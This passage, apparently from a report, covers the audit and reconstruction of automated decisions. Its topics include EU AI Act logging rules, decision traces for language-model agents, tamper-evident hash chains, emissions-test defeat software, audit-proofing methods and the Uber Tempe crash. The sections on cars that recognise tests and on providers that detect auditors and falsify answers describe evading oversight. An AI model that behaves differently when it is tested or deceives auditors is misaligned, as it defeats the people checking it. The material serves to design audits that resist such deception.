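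No common format for such records exists. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 formats and found none that covered all of the model, the business rules, the links to other systems and the human supervision. Solozobov's own format covers all four, with a separate group of fields for human overrides. For a machine-learned model, it records only the circumstances of an output, such as the data, the version and the authorisation, and not the model's internal reasoning. An auditor has to investigate that reasoning by other means, starting from the record.

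### Updates, language models and agents

Lenders refit their models routinely, so a record that names "credit model 4.2" is useless unless someone has kept that version and a computer setup that can still run it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* also recommends identifying the version of the training data and the run that produced the model, so that engineers can reconstruct how it was built. If the model runs on a software company's servers, the lender needs a contract that prohibits the company from deleting old versions. A system that learns from every case changes after each one, so the provider would have to store regular copies and every update in between.

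The same version of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, even when engineers set its "temperature" to zero, which should remove chance from its choice of words. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words) before diverging. They diverged because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, slightly changes the arithmetic. Software that calculates the same way for every batch size removed the variation. Even then, a rerun is reliable only on the same type of hardware with the same software versions, so Mahale wants both in the record.

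A bank that uses a language model should therefore store the model's full input and output, because it may never be able to generate the same output again. The bank can still rerun the model 100 times to estimate how often it would refuse someone like the decorator.

An agent makes many such calls and also uses outside tools. Suppose the bank's agent looks up the decorator's business in a public register, requests her credit file, has a language model write an assessment and emails the refusal. Mahale lists twelve requirements for records of this process. The first few let an inspector reconstruct what happened. They require each step's record to include a case number, its position in the sequence, a link to the step whose output it used, a type, and its inputs and outputs. Mahale says most monitoring tools already record this information.

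To find out which step made the difference, an inspector has to change one step and rerun those after it. This requires further information:

- The register entry and the credit file as they stood when the agent read them, because both may have changed since.
- A label on every tool that affects the outside world. Otherwise the rerun might send the decorator a second refusal.
- The source of each random choice, which must depend only on the case, the step and the number of the repetition. The later steps can then repeat the same random choices when the inspector changes an earlier one.

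The last item is easy to overlook. In a small constructed example, Mahale proves that if the later steps make fresh random choices, a step with no influence on the result has exactly the same measured effect as the decisive step. Making the random choices reusable adds no overhead if it is designed in from the start, but nobody can add it afterwards. Mahale derived the requirements from theory, and no provider has yet tried to meet them.

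### The people around the system

Even a perfect record of 14 October would not explain why the bank's limit was 6 per cent. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that records should cover the whole process, including its human and organisational parts. They call this reviewability and base it on administrative law, in which courts examine how a public body reached its decision. They divide the process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and ask what a reviewer would need from each stage.

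At the bank, the commissioning records would show who chose the limit, what the bank asked the software company to build and which alternatives it rejected. The model-building records would describe the old loans and the tests. The decision-making records would include the fields in the table, the clerk's training and the number of files he had to close that day. The investigation records would show what the bank did about earlier complaints from the same part of town. Together, these records would help an auditor decide whether to blame the clerk, since the fault may lie in a target that his manager set months earlier.

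*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes something similar for the handling of a single case. The proposed logs would record when authority passed between people and the system, whether the system kept to its declared role, how people corrected mistakes and who was responsible for the final decision. Ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors contain little of this.

### What the AI Act requires

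The AI Act divides record-keeping between the provider and the deployer:

| Provision | Who must do what | Period | Position for credit scoring in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 11 and 18 | Provider writes and keeps technical documentation | Ten years | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Article 12 | Provider builds in automatic logging | The system's lifetime | Postponed to December 2027 |
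| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer keep the logs under their control | At least six months | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Article 72 | Provider monitors the system's performance after sale | The system's lifetime | Formally applies; template for the plan due by 2 September 2027 |
| Article 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | 15 days, or less in severe cases | Formally applies |

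The technical documentation describes the system in general, including how its components fit together, while the logs should show what it did on particular occasions. The rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and the deployer's own monitoring. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result.

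For credit scoring, the Act prescribes no minimum contents. Technical standards could supply them, but Mahale found that the Commission's request for a logging standard only tells the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. A draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026. A log with the entry "score 9.0, accepted" might therefore comply, though it would not show whether the clerk could have done anything else. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) likewise argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty without providing any evidence that effective human oversight was possible.

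Mahale also notes that the documentation must last twenty times as long as the logs. If the bank deleted its logs after six months, the auditor would arrive eight months too late. But the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and six months is hard to justify for loans, since the dispute over CK's phone contract lasted more than five years. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks must also keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. Those records may last longer, but nobody designed the rules for them for reconstructing a model's output.

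Authorities can demand the documentation and the training data under Article 74. They can see the source code only if they give reasons and have exhausted the other evidence or found it insufficient. Article 21 gives them a separate right to the logs, which takes effect at the same time as the other postponed duties. Mahale notes that the provider chooses how detailed these records are.

### Reporting serious incidents

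*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify.

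After reporting, the provider must investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause before it tells the authorities. If the software company refitted the credit model the day after a complaint and kept no copy of the old one, it could destroy the main evidence.

Mahale argues that for about sixteen months, until December 2027, providers have to investigate incidents and deployers have to explain decisions, but nobody has to keep the necessary records. The dates are right, but in practice the exemption for older systems, which deprives Article 86 of most of its effect, seems to weaken Article 73 in the same way. The bank still can't safely do without records in the meantime, because the GDPR requires it to explain the procedure it actually applied to the decorator's data, and it can hardly do that without knowing what the procedure was.

 

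The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, but it presented only a draft, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes a single system causes each incident. They point to pricing software at German fuel stations, where programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the companies. Each company's log might look normal on its own, so an investigator would need all of them, with synchronized timestamps.

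### Recorders in cars and robots

Vehicle law is more specific about what to record. Since July 2024, every new car in the EU has needed an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking around the time of a collision. For cars that can keep their lane without the driver's help, UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a recorder that logs when the automated system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to identify the software version.

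Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a record of a car's position whenever control passes between the driver and the automated driving system. It normally requires deletion of the data after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

These recorders can show how fast a car was going and whether a person or the software was driving. They generally can't show why the software failed to brake for a cyclist, because that depends on what its sensors detected and how it classified the result. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots carry a recorder, modelled on the flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. If a care robot failed to raise the alarm after a resident fell, investigators could then check whether it had missed the fall or had detected it and done nothing.

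### Disclosure in court

The injured cyclist would usually have no access to the car's records. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive addresses this for products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it as an online service, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

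Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than hand over millions of lines of log data. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

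A manufacturer that kept no log has nothing to disclose, which might seem to give it an advantage. The directive's recitals limit this advantage by treating the lack of a legally required logging function as a breach of safety rules, which also leads to a presumption of defect. Manufacturers have a stronger incentive to keep no log where the law doesn't require one.

Member states must adopt the directive by 9 December 2026. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers, though a supplier's refusal does not create a presumption against the manufacturer. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

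The decorator can't use the directive because it covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not the financial consequences of a refused loan.

### Making a record hard to falsify

The bank keeps the evidence that may be used against it, so the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has changed the records. One method is a hash chain, which uses a hash function to turn any data into a short code. Changing a single character produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same code.

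hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

1. The software calculates a hash of the first record.
2. It hashes the second record together with the first hash, the third together with the second hash, and so on.
3. Every evening, the bank sends the latest hash to an outside body.
4. The auditor later recalculates the chain from the stored records and compares the result with the hash that the outside body holds.

If someone changes the decorator's 9.0 per cent to 5.0, her record's hash changes, and so do all the later hashes. Without the third step, the bank could recalculate the whole chain after the change. An employee could still alter a record before the evening, and the chain can't restore a deleted record.

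Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes and could help with trade secrets:

1. Before the first application, the bank chooses a long random number r and publishes c = H(model, r). Nobody can work out the model from c, and the bank can't later find another model that fits it.
2. It makes similar commitments to each applicant's data and to any random seed.
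3. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the committed model produced the result from the committed data, without revealing either.
4. In a dispute, the bank gives the model and r to the court, which recalculates c.

Without the random number, someone could work out the income by hashing every plausible value and seeing which one matched. The method proves that the bank applied the model it had committed to, but not that the model was fair or the income correct. The proofs also take a lot of computing for large models, whereas the commitments take little.

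Neither method helps if the logging software leaves something out, for example by dropping entries when the server is busy. The DFG's *Programming Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a CPEC project that plans a "verifying compiler" for monitoring, which would turn a description of what to observe into a program and prove that the program matches the description. The auditor could then rely on the program to capture what the description specifies, though the description might still omit the clerk's screen.

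### Privacy, cost and convenient gaps

A complete record contains the decorator's finances and a minute-by-minute account of the clerk's work. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and a hash chain makes deletion difficult. One solution is to store each person's data separately under its own encryption key and put only a commitment in the chain. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data, the key and the random number used in the commitment, and the chain remains intact.

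Deleting too much also harms applicants. An auditor needs some information about which applicants were women or members of ethnic minorities to check whether the bank treated them worse. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new Article 4a of the AI Act that allows providers, and in some cases deployers, to use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

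Storage costs matter little for an ordinary credit model. At 10 kilobytes per record, a million decisions take up 10 gigabytes. But Mahale requires, among other things, keeping the probabilities from which a language model chose each token, or a summary of them. For a 1,000-token answer and a 100,000-token vocabulary, storing every probability at two bytes each would take 200 megabytes, or 200 terabytes for a million answers.

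Solozobov suggests keeping basic records for every decision, more detail for a sample or for cases above a threshold, and full records where the stakes are high. If a bank kept full records only of refusals, since those cause the complaints, the auditor would have no full records of similar approvals to compare with the decorator's refusal.

A company can also log only what is harmless to it. It might store every score but no fairness alarms, and the hash chain would then protect this incomplete log. A supervisory authority could make this harder by setting the list of fields before the system goes into use. The bank could also print a record number and hash on every decision letter, so that the decorator could prove her record had existed if the bank later failed to produce it.

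## How inspectors test a system and reconstruct causes

With a complete record of 14 October, the auditor can reconstruct what the bank's system did in the decorator's case. But the auditor can't tell from the record whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, or which of the recorded facts led to the refusal. To find out, inspectors can test the system from outside, examine the model itself, or rerun the recorded case with something changed.

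### Cars that recognised the test

Inspectors without access to a system's software have to start by testing its behavior from outside, as Europe's regulators did with diesel cars. Each new car model had to pass a laboratory emissions test on rollers, in which the driver followed a fixed speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), for about 20 minutes. Biewer and colleagues point out that the fixed profile made cheating a trivial programming task. Carmakers wrote software that recognized the test and turned off exhaust cleaning under other conditions, and they installed it in millions of cars over more than ten years.

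Biewer and colleagues call this software doping, the secret addition of a function that works against the user's interest. Repeating the official test can't expose it, because the software detects the test and keeps emissions low. High emissions on a completely different trip aren't conclusive either, since any car emits more when it tows a caravan up a mountain. Inspectors need trips that are different enough from the official test to go undetected, but similar enough that the differences can't explain much higher emissions.

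A definition called robust cleanness expresses this idea as a formula. For a system that always responds to the same input in the same way, it requires that at every moment k:

if d_In(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κᵢ for every j ≤ k, then d_Out(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κₒ

Here i is a standard input, such as the official speed profile, i′ is any other input, and o and o′ are their outputs. The functions d_In and d_Out measure the distances between inputs and between outputs, and κᵢ and κₒ are the tolerances for each. As long as the driver stays close to the official profile, the emissions must stay close to the official result. Once the driver strays outside the tolerance, the condition no longer applies to the rest of the trip.

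Some systems can respond to the same input in several ways. The definition requires that, near a standard input, such a system do nothing too far from its standard behaviour and still be able to do everything it does in the standard case, within the tolerance.

The standard inputs, the distances and the tolerances form the contract. The fairness monitor for applicants uses a more general contract, where a function replaces the two fixed tolerances. Cars are the easier case because speed and exhaust gas are measured in units that everyone accepts, whereas people disagree about how similar two applicants are.

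Robust cleanness compares a car's emissions on the road only with the same car's emissions on the official test. A car that pollutes as heavily on the test as on the road satisfies it, so inspectors still need the ordinary legal limits to catch that car.

### Two Audi A6 cars

Biewer and colleagues applied the definition to two diesel Audi A6 cars, one approved in 2020 and its successor from 2021. They could not test thousands of speed profiles on real cars because laboratory time is expensive and rental companies usually forbid such tests. The researchers also did not trust a simulation supplied by the manufacturer. Instead, they used a phone app to record speed, acceleration and nitrogen oxides (NOx) every second through the cars' diagnostic ports on six road trips.

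From these recordings they built a simple predictor. It estimates the NOx for a given speed and acceleration by averaging all values recorded within 2 km/h of that speed and 2 m/s² of that acceleration. They then used a random search, like the one in the fairness monitor, to look for the speed profile with the worst predicted result among those that stay within 15 km/h of the NEDC at every second.

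They set the output tolerance to the extra NOx that the law allows on the road. The laboratory limit is 80 mg/km, and the road-test limit is 168 mg/km for cars approved up to 2020 and 120 mg/km for later ones, so the tolerances are 88 and 40 mg/km.

| NOx in mg/km | 2020 car | 2021 car |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted on the NEDC | 86 | 9 |
| Tolerance | 88 | 40 |
| Highest value the contract allows | 174 | 49 |
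| Highest value the search found | 182 | 11 |
| Margin | −8 | +38 |

The paper gives the older car's limit as 84 + 88 = 172, but its other figures, including the breach of 8, imply 86 + 88 = 174. The newer car kept its large margin even after 100 separate searches.

These results are predictions, because nobody drove the profiles that the search found. The breach is also small enough to disappear if the predictor is off by 5 per cent. The predictor accepts acceleration values 2 m/s² apart, a difference large enough to take a car from 0 to 100 km/h in about 14 seconds, so it mixes gentle and fairly brisk driving. It also ignores everything except speed and acceleration. If a car reduced its exhaust cleaning on cold days, and all the recordings came from warm ones, the search would find nothing. However, earlier work had already found the 2020 car breaking the rules for road tests, so a breach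 is not surprising.

Biewer and colleagues propose that inspectors record a system in ordinary use, build a predictor of its behaviour, search the predictor for an input that breaches the contract, and then try that input on the real system. If the real system also breaches the contract, the inspectors have their evidence. If not, they add the new measurements to the predictor and search again. This procedure would suit any machine that inspectors can't test thousands of times automatically.

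Regulators have since replaced the NEDC with a more realistic cycle and added tests on public roads. The new laboratory test still follows a single fixed profile, so without the road tests a carmaker could try the same trick.

### Audits that the company can recognise

A scoring system can detect an auditor as easily as engine software detected the rollers used in emissions tests. Auditors usually announce themselves, and even if they don't, a company can often identify their queries and give them fairer answers than its customers get. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta runs a public library of its advertisements, searchable by keyword. It monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, repeatedly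 ran the same searches and deleted what they returned. This made the service look cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

Very few false answers may be enough. Suppose a regulator allows the bank's approval rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points, and the real difference is 6. The regulator submits 200 male and 200 female test applicants. The smallest number of answers the bank has to falsify is

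m = (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up

where d is the real difference, ε the permitted one and n_min the size of the smaller group. The result is 0.01 × 200, or two answers out of 400. If only 20 of the test applicants were women, one would do.

An auditor can set a trap by including some applicants for whom the true answer is already known, for example because someone has applied as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one false answer as

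P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here k is the number of traps, n the number of test applicants and q the probability that the company fails to recognise a trap. With 20 perfect traps among the 400 applicants, the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a bank that falsifies two answers. If the bank has to falsify 20, the chance rises to 64 per cent. Auditors therefore want to force a dishonest company to falsify more answers.

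Godinot and colleagues do this by hiding the real audit inside a larger one:

1. The company answers a list of cases much longer than the auditor needs.
2. It sends the auditor a digest of all the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
3. The auditor retrieves only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval, which keeps the company from learning which ones.

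A company that doesn't know which answers count has to falsify many more to be fairly sure of passing. The method needs no change to the model and adds little computation. But the company knows that the whole list belongs to an audit, and could answer all of it with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. The auditor therefore still needs the traps and the legal power to impose the procedure.

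The traps are one way for auditors to use knowledge the company doesn't expect them to have. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalises how auditors can use what they already know about the correct answers, and Godinot and colleagues add that this works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditors know. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) mentions comparing the answers with an independent trusted source. At the bank, the auditor could compare the model's answers with the decision letters. If the auditor resubmits 50 past applications and the same version of the model gives different scores from those in the letters, the bank needs to explain the difference.

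Cryptographic proofs offer stronger guarantees that the company used the model it committed to, but *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes them as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted. Secure hardware can also guarantee that a particular program ran, if the auditor trusts the hardware's manufacturer.

All these safeguards assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* considers a company that colludes with one of several auditors to distort their joint result. Its method compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones rather than with other auditors' reports, because an honest auditor may have unusual cases.

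### What access to the model adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need, at a minimum, to be able to query the system. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself and work for any kind of model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The Japanese case shows that this is too optimistic, because the guarantee holds only if the auditor and the customers reach the same system and it responds to both in the same way.

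More access gives auditors other ways to check. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish queries alone from access to a model's inner workings and access to the information around it. For the bank's auditor, the differences might look like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Compare the scores of chosen applicants | Whether customers get the same scores, and what happens in cases nobody tried |
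| The model's internal numbers and intermediate results | Calculate which small changes would alter a score most, look for hidden patterns, train a copy further to see what emerges | Whether customers face this copy of the model, and why the provider built it this way |
| Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Check how the provider built the model, and aim tests at known weak points | Whether the files are complete and accurate |

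The last row can save a lot of searching. If the provider's own tests showed that the model did badly on people with irregular incomes, the auditor can start there. With queries alone, the auditor might need thousands of invented applicants to find the same weakness. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it. For example, a finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence after 400 queries than after a month with the model and its training data.

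For a credit model, the auditor could ask for a copy and run it on another computer, so the company would have no chance to answer differently. The auditor would also have to check that the copy's digital fingerprint matches the one in the decorator's record, because otherwise the bank could hand over a better-behaved model.

Inspectors can answer narrower questions with interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's intermediate results. Suppose the auditor suspects that the bank's neural network infers applicants' ethnic origin from their postcodes and other data. The auditor can train a small second model, called a probe, to predict origin from the network's intermediate results. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

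To test that, the auditor replaces the relevant intermediate results with those from another applicant and lets the calculation continue. If the decorator's risk falls from 9 to 5 per cent, the replaced values affected it. The auditor still has to check that those values carried information only about origin and not also about, for example, income. If the risk doesn't change, the network may still use her origin, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. The test is therefore better at confirming that a model uses origin than at ruling it out.

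*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues judge the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

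They also want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Companies alter their systems so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Godinot and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and political polarisation in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. At the bank, a finding about credit model 4.2 should lapse when version 4.3 arrives.

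### The cause of one refusal

An inspector can know how a model behaves in general without knowing why it refused a particular person. In *Towards a Science of Perspicuous Computing*, Hermanns (2019) considered it virtually impossible to give scientifically sound answers about the exact reasons for a particular automated decision. Part of the difficulty is defining "cause".

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed three payments, and also anyone who has less than two years of accounts and wants to borrow more than four months' income. One applicant meets both conditions for refusal. If either condition had not applied, the lender would still have refused because of the other,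 so by the but-for test neither caused the refusal.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of particular events, that deals with such cases. They proposed it in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. It starts from a model M, a set of equations for how the variables depend on each other, and the actual background circumstances u. The facts X = x are then an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

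- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and everything in W had kept its actual value w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test.

For the applicant with two problems, let P = 1 if she has missed three payments, A = 1 if she fails the rule on accounts, and R = 1 if the lender refuses. The equation is R = max(P, A), and in her case all three variables equal 1.

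1. Try P alone. With P set to 0, R is still 1 because A is 1. Keeping A at its actual value doesn't help, so AC2 fails.
2. Try A alone. AC2 fails for the same reason.
3. Try both together. With P and A set to 0, R is 0, so AC2 holds. Neither works alone, so AC3 holds too.

The cause is therefore the combination of the two problems, and each is part of it. The two older versions of the definition call each problem a cause in its own right, because they let an inspector test it with the other set to a value it didn't actually have.

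The answer changes if the lender's software checks the payments first and stops as soon as a rule applies. The model then includes two more variables, F₁ for the first rule taking effect and F₂ for the second. F₁ equals P, F₂ is 1 only if A is 1 and F₁ is 0, and R = max(F₁, F₂). The actual values were F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. With P set to 0 and F₂ kept at 0, R becomes 0, so the missed payments caused the refusal by themselves. Setting A to 0 never makes R 0, whichever other variables are kept at their actual values, so the accounts are not a cause. Halpern uses a well-known example with the same structure, in which Suzy's stone shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have.

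This answer is right for an inspector who wants to know what happened, but it would be poor advice for the applicant. If she only waits until her missed payments are out of date, the lender may refuse her again because of her accounts.

The result also depends on which variables the inspector includes. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match strike a dry forest, and either would have burnt it down. In the simplest model, each is part of the cause. If the inspector adds a variable for the match starting the fire without lightning, the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern sees this as an advantage because the choice of variables reflects what people want to know. With the lender's software, the code shows which rule comes first, so an inspector can justify the extra variables. Without such evidence, an inspector should report how the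 result changes with the model.

Philosophers and computer scientists still argue about how to define actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. It compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to the one Halpern published in 2015. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful.

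For an inspector with a good record, it is useful because replaying a case amounts to testing AC2:

1. The inspector reruns the recorded case unchanged and checks that the risk comes out at 9.0 per cent. If it doesn't, the rerun may be testing a different system.
2. The inspector changes one fact, such as the postcode, and runs the case again. Any steps that should stay as they were keep their recorded values, including random choices.
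3. If the risk is now 6 per cent or less, so that the system would have recommended the loan, the original value was a cause of the recommendation to refuse.
4. If no single change is enough, the inspector tries pairs and then larger combinations.

If a decision uses 20 facts, an inspector can change any one of them, any of 190 pairs or any of 1,140 groups of three, and each fact can take many other values. The inspector has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, because almost any refusal would turn into an approval if the applicant earned a million euros a month.

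### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system, which was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs:

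| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classified as | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | Radar detected her; the software did not place her in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Changed back and forth between the two predictions |
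| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around her, and a one-second block on braking began |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | The block ended; the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alarm |
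| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator took the wheel, which switched the system off |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had therefore detected the woman in good time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had deliberately blocked braking for one second in an emergency, relying on the operator to step in, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

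Investigators then considered whether the crash would have happened with different systems running. The Volvo had come with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking active, in 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. This version would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and prevented the crash.

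Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, an independent British organisation, supported Volvo's result by repeating the scene on a test track with a motorised dummy. The car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's simulation is less informative about causes, because the new software differed from the old in several ways. It kept the earlier positions of reclassified objects, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer blocked braking. To find out which change mattered, someone would have to replay the crash with one change at a time.

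Whether the block on braking was a cause depends partly on whether the outcome in question is the collision or the woman's death. According to the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the block began. Police tests on that road showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, well above the software's limit of 0.71 g. At the higher rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to act, so the car would perhaps still have hit her, but much more slowly, and she might have survived.

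### Causes outside the software

The driving logs explain only part of what happened. A camera inside the car showed that the operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, including almost all of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

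Investigators also returned to the road at night and found that the street lights lit the woman's path well enough for a driver to see her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Other causes dated from months earlier. Uber originally put two people in each test car but cut this to one about five months before the crash. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had no safety department, and its safety manager was the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. Arizona let companies test such cars and did not review their safety plans. Investigators had to learn these things from interviews, company documents and state rules, because no recorder in the car could have captured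 them.

The NTSB also considered why the operator had stopped watching. People are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Her distraction was her own failure, but also a typical effect of the job Uber had designed.

The crash resembles a version of Halpern's forest fire example in which the forest burns only if there is both lightning and a match. The woman would probably have survived if the software had made no errors, if the Volvo brakes had been active, or if the operator had not been distracted. Each of the three factors was therefore a cause by the but-for test and by all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Uber and Volvo had switched the brakes off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo could not resolve conflicting commands to brake. After the crash, Uber changed its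 radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the commands, so keeping the brakes active had been a realistic alternative.

### Why a cause is not yet a fault

The NTSB ranked the causes, which none of the definitions does. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety management, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. This ranking is a judgement that draws on what people in each position should have done, and other investigators might have put Uber first.

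The NTSB's task is to prevent further accidents, and it does not assign fault or blame. Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The NTSB can therefore include causes for which nobody may be legally liable.

To find someone at fault, a court usually has to establish that they had a duty and failed to fulfil it, and often that they could have foreseen the harm. Volvo had enabled Uber to switch off the emergency braking, and the crash would probably not have happened if it hadn't. This doesn't make Volvo negligent, since there was a technical reason to allow it and Uber had undertaken to supervise the car. Similarly, a replay may show that the decorator's postcode caused the system to recommend refusing her loan, but whether the bank broke the law depends on what the postcode was a proxy for and whether the bank had a good enough reason to use it.

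If someone drove the 2020 Audi through the profile that the search found and measured 182 mg/km, the car would have breached the contract that Biewer and colleagues assumed. That would not prove that anyone had programmed it to cheat. Engineers may have tuned the exhaust cleaning badly, and the search can't distinguish bad tuning from fraud. An inspector would need the source code, internal documents or witnesses to show intent.

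Some kinds of liability don't require fault. Under the EU's new product liability rules, for example, a replay could supply much of what an injured person needs.

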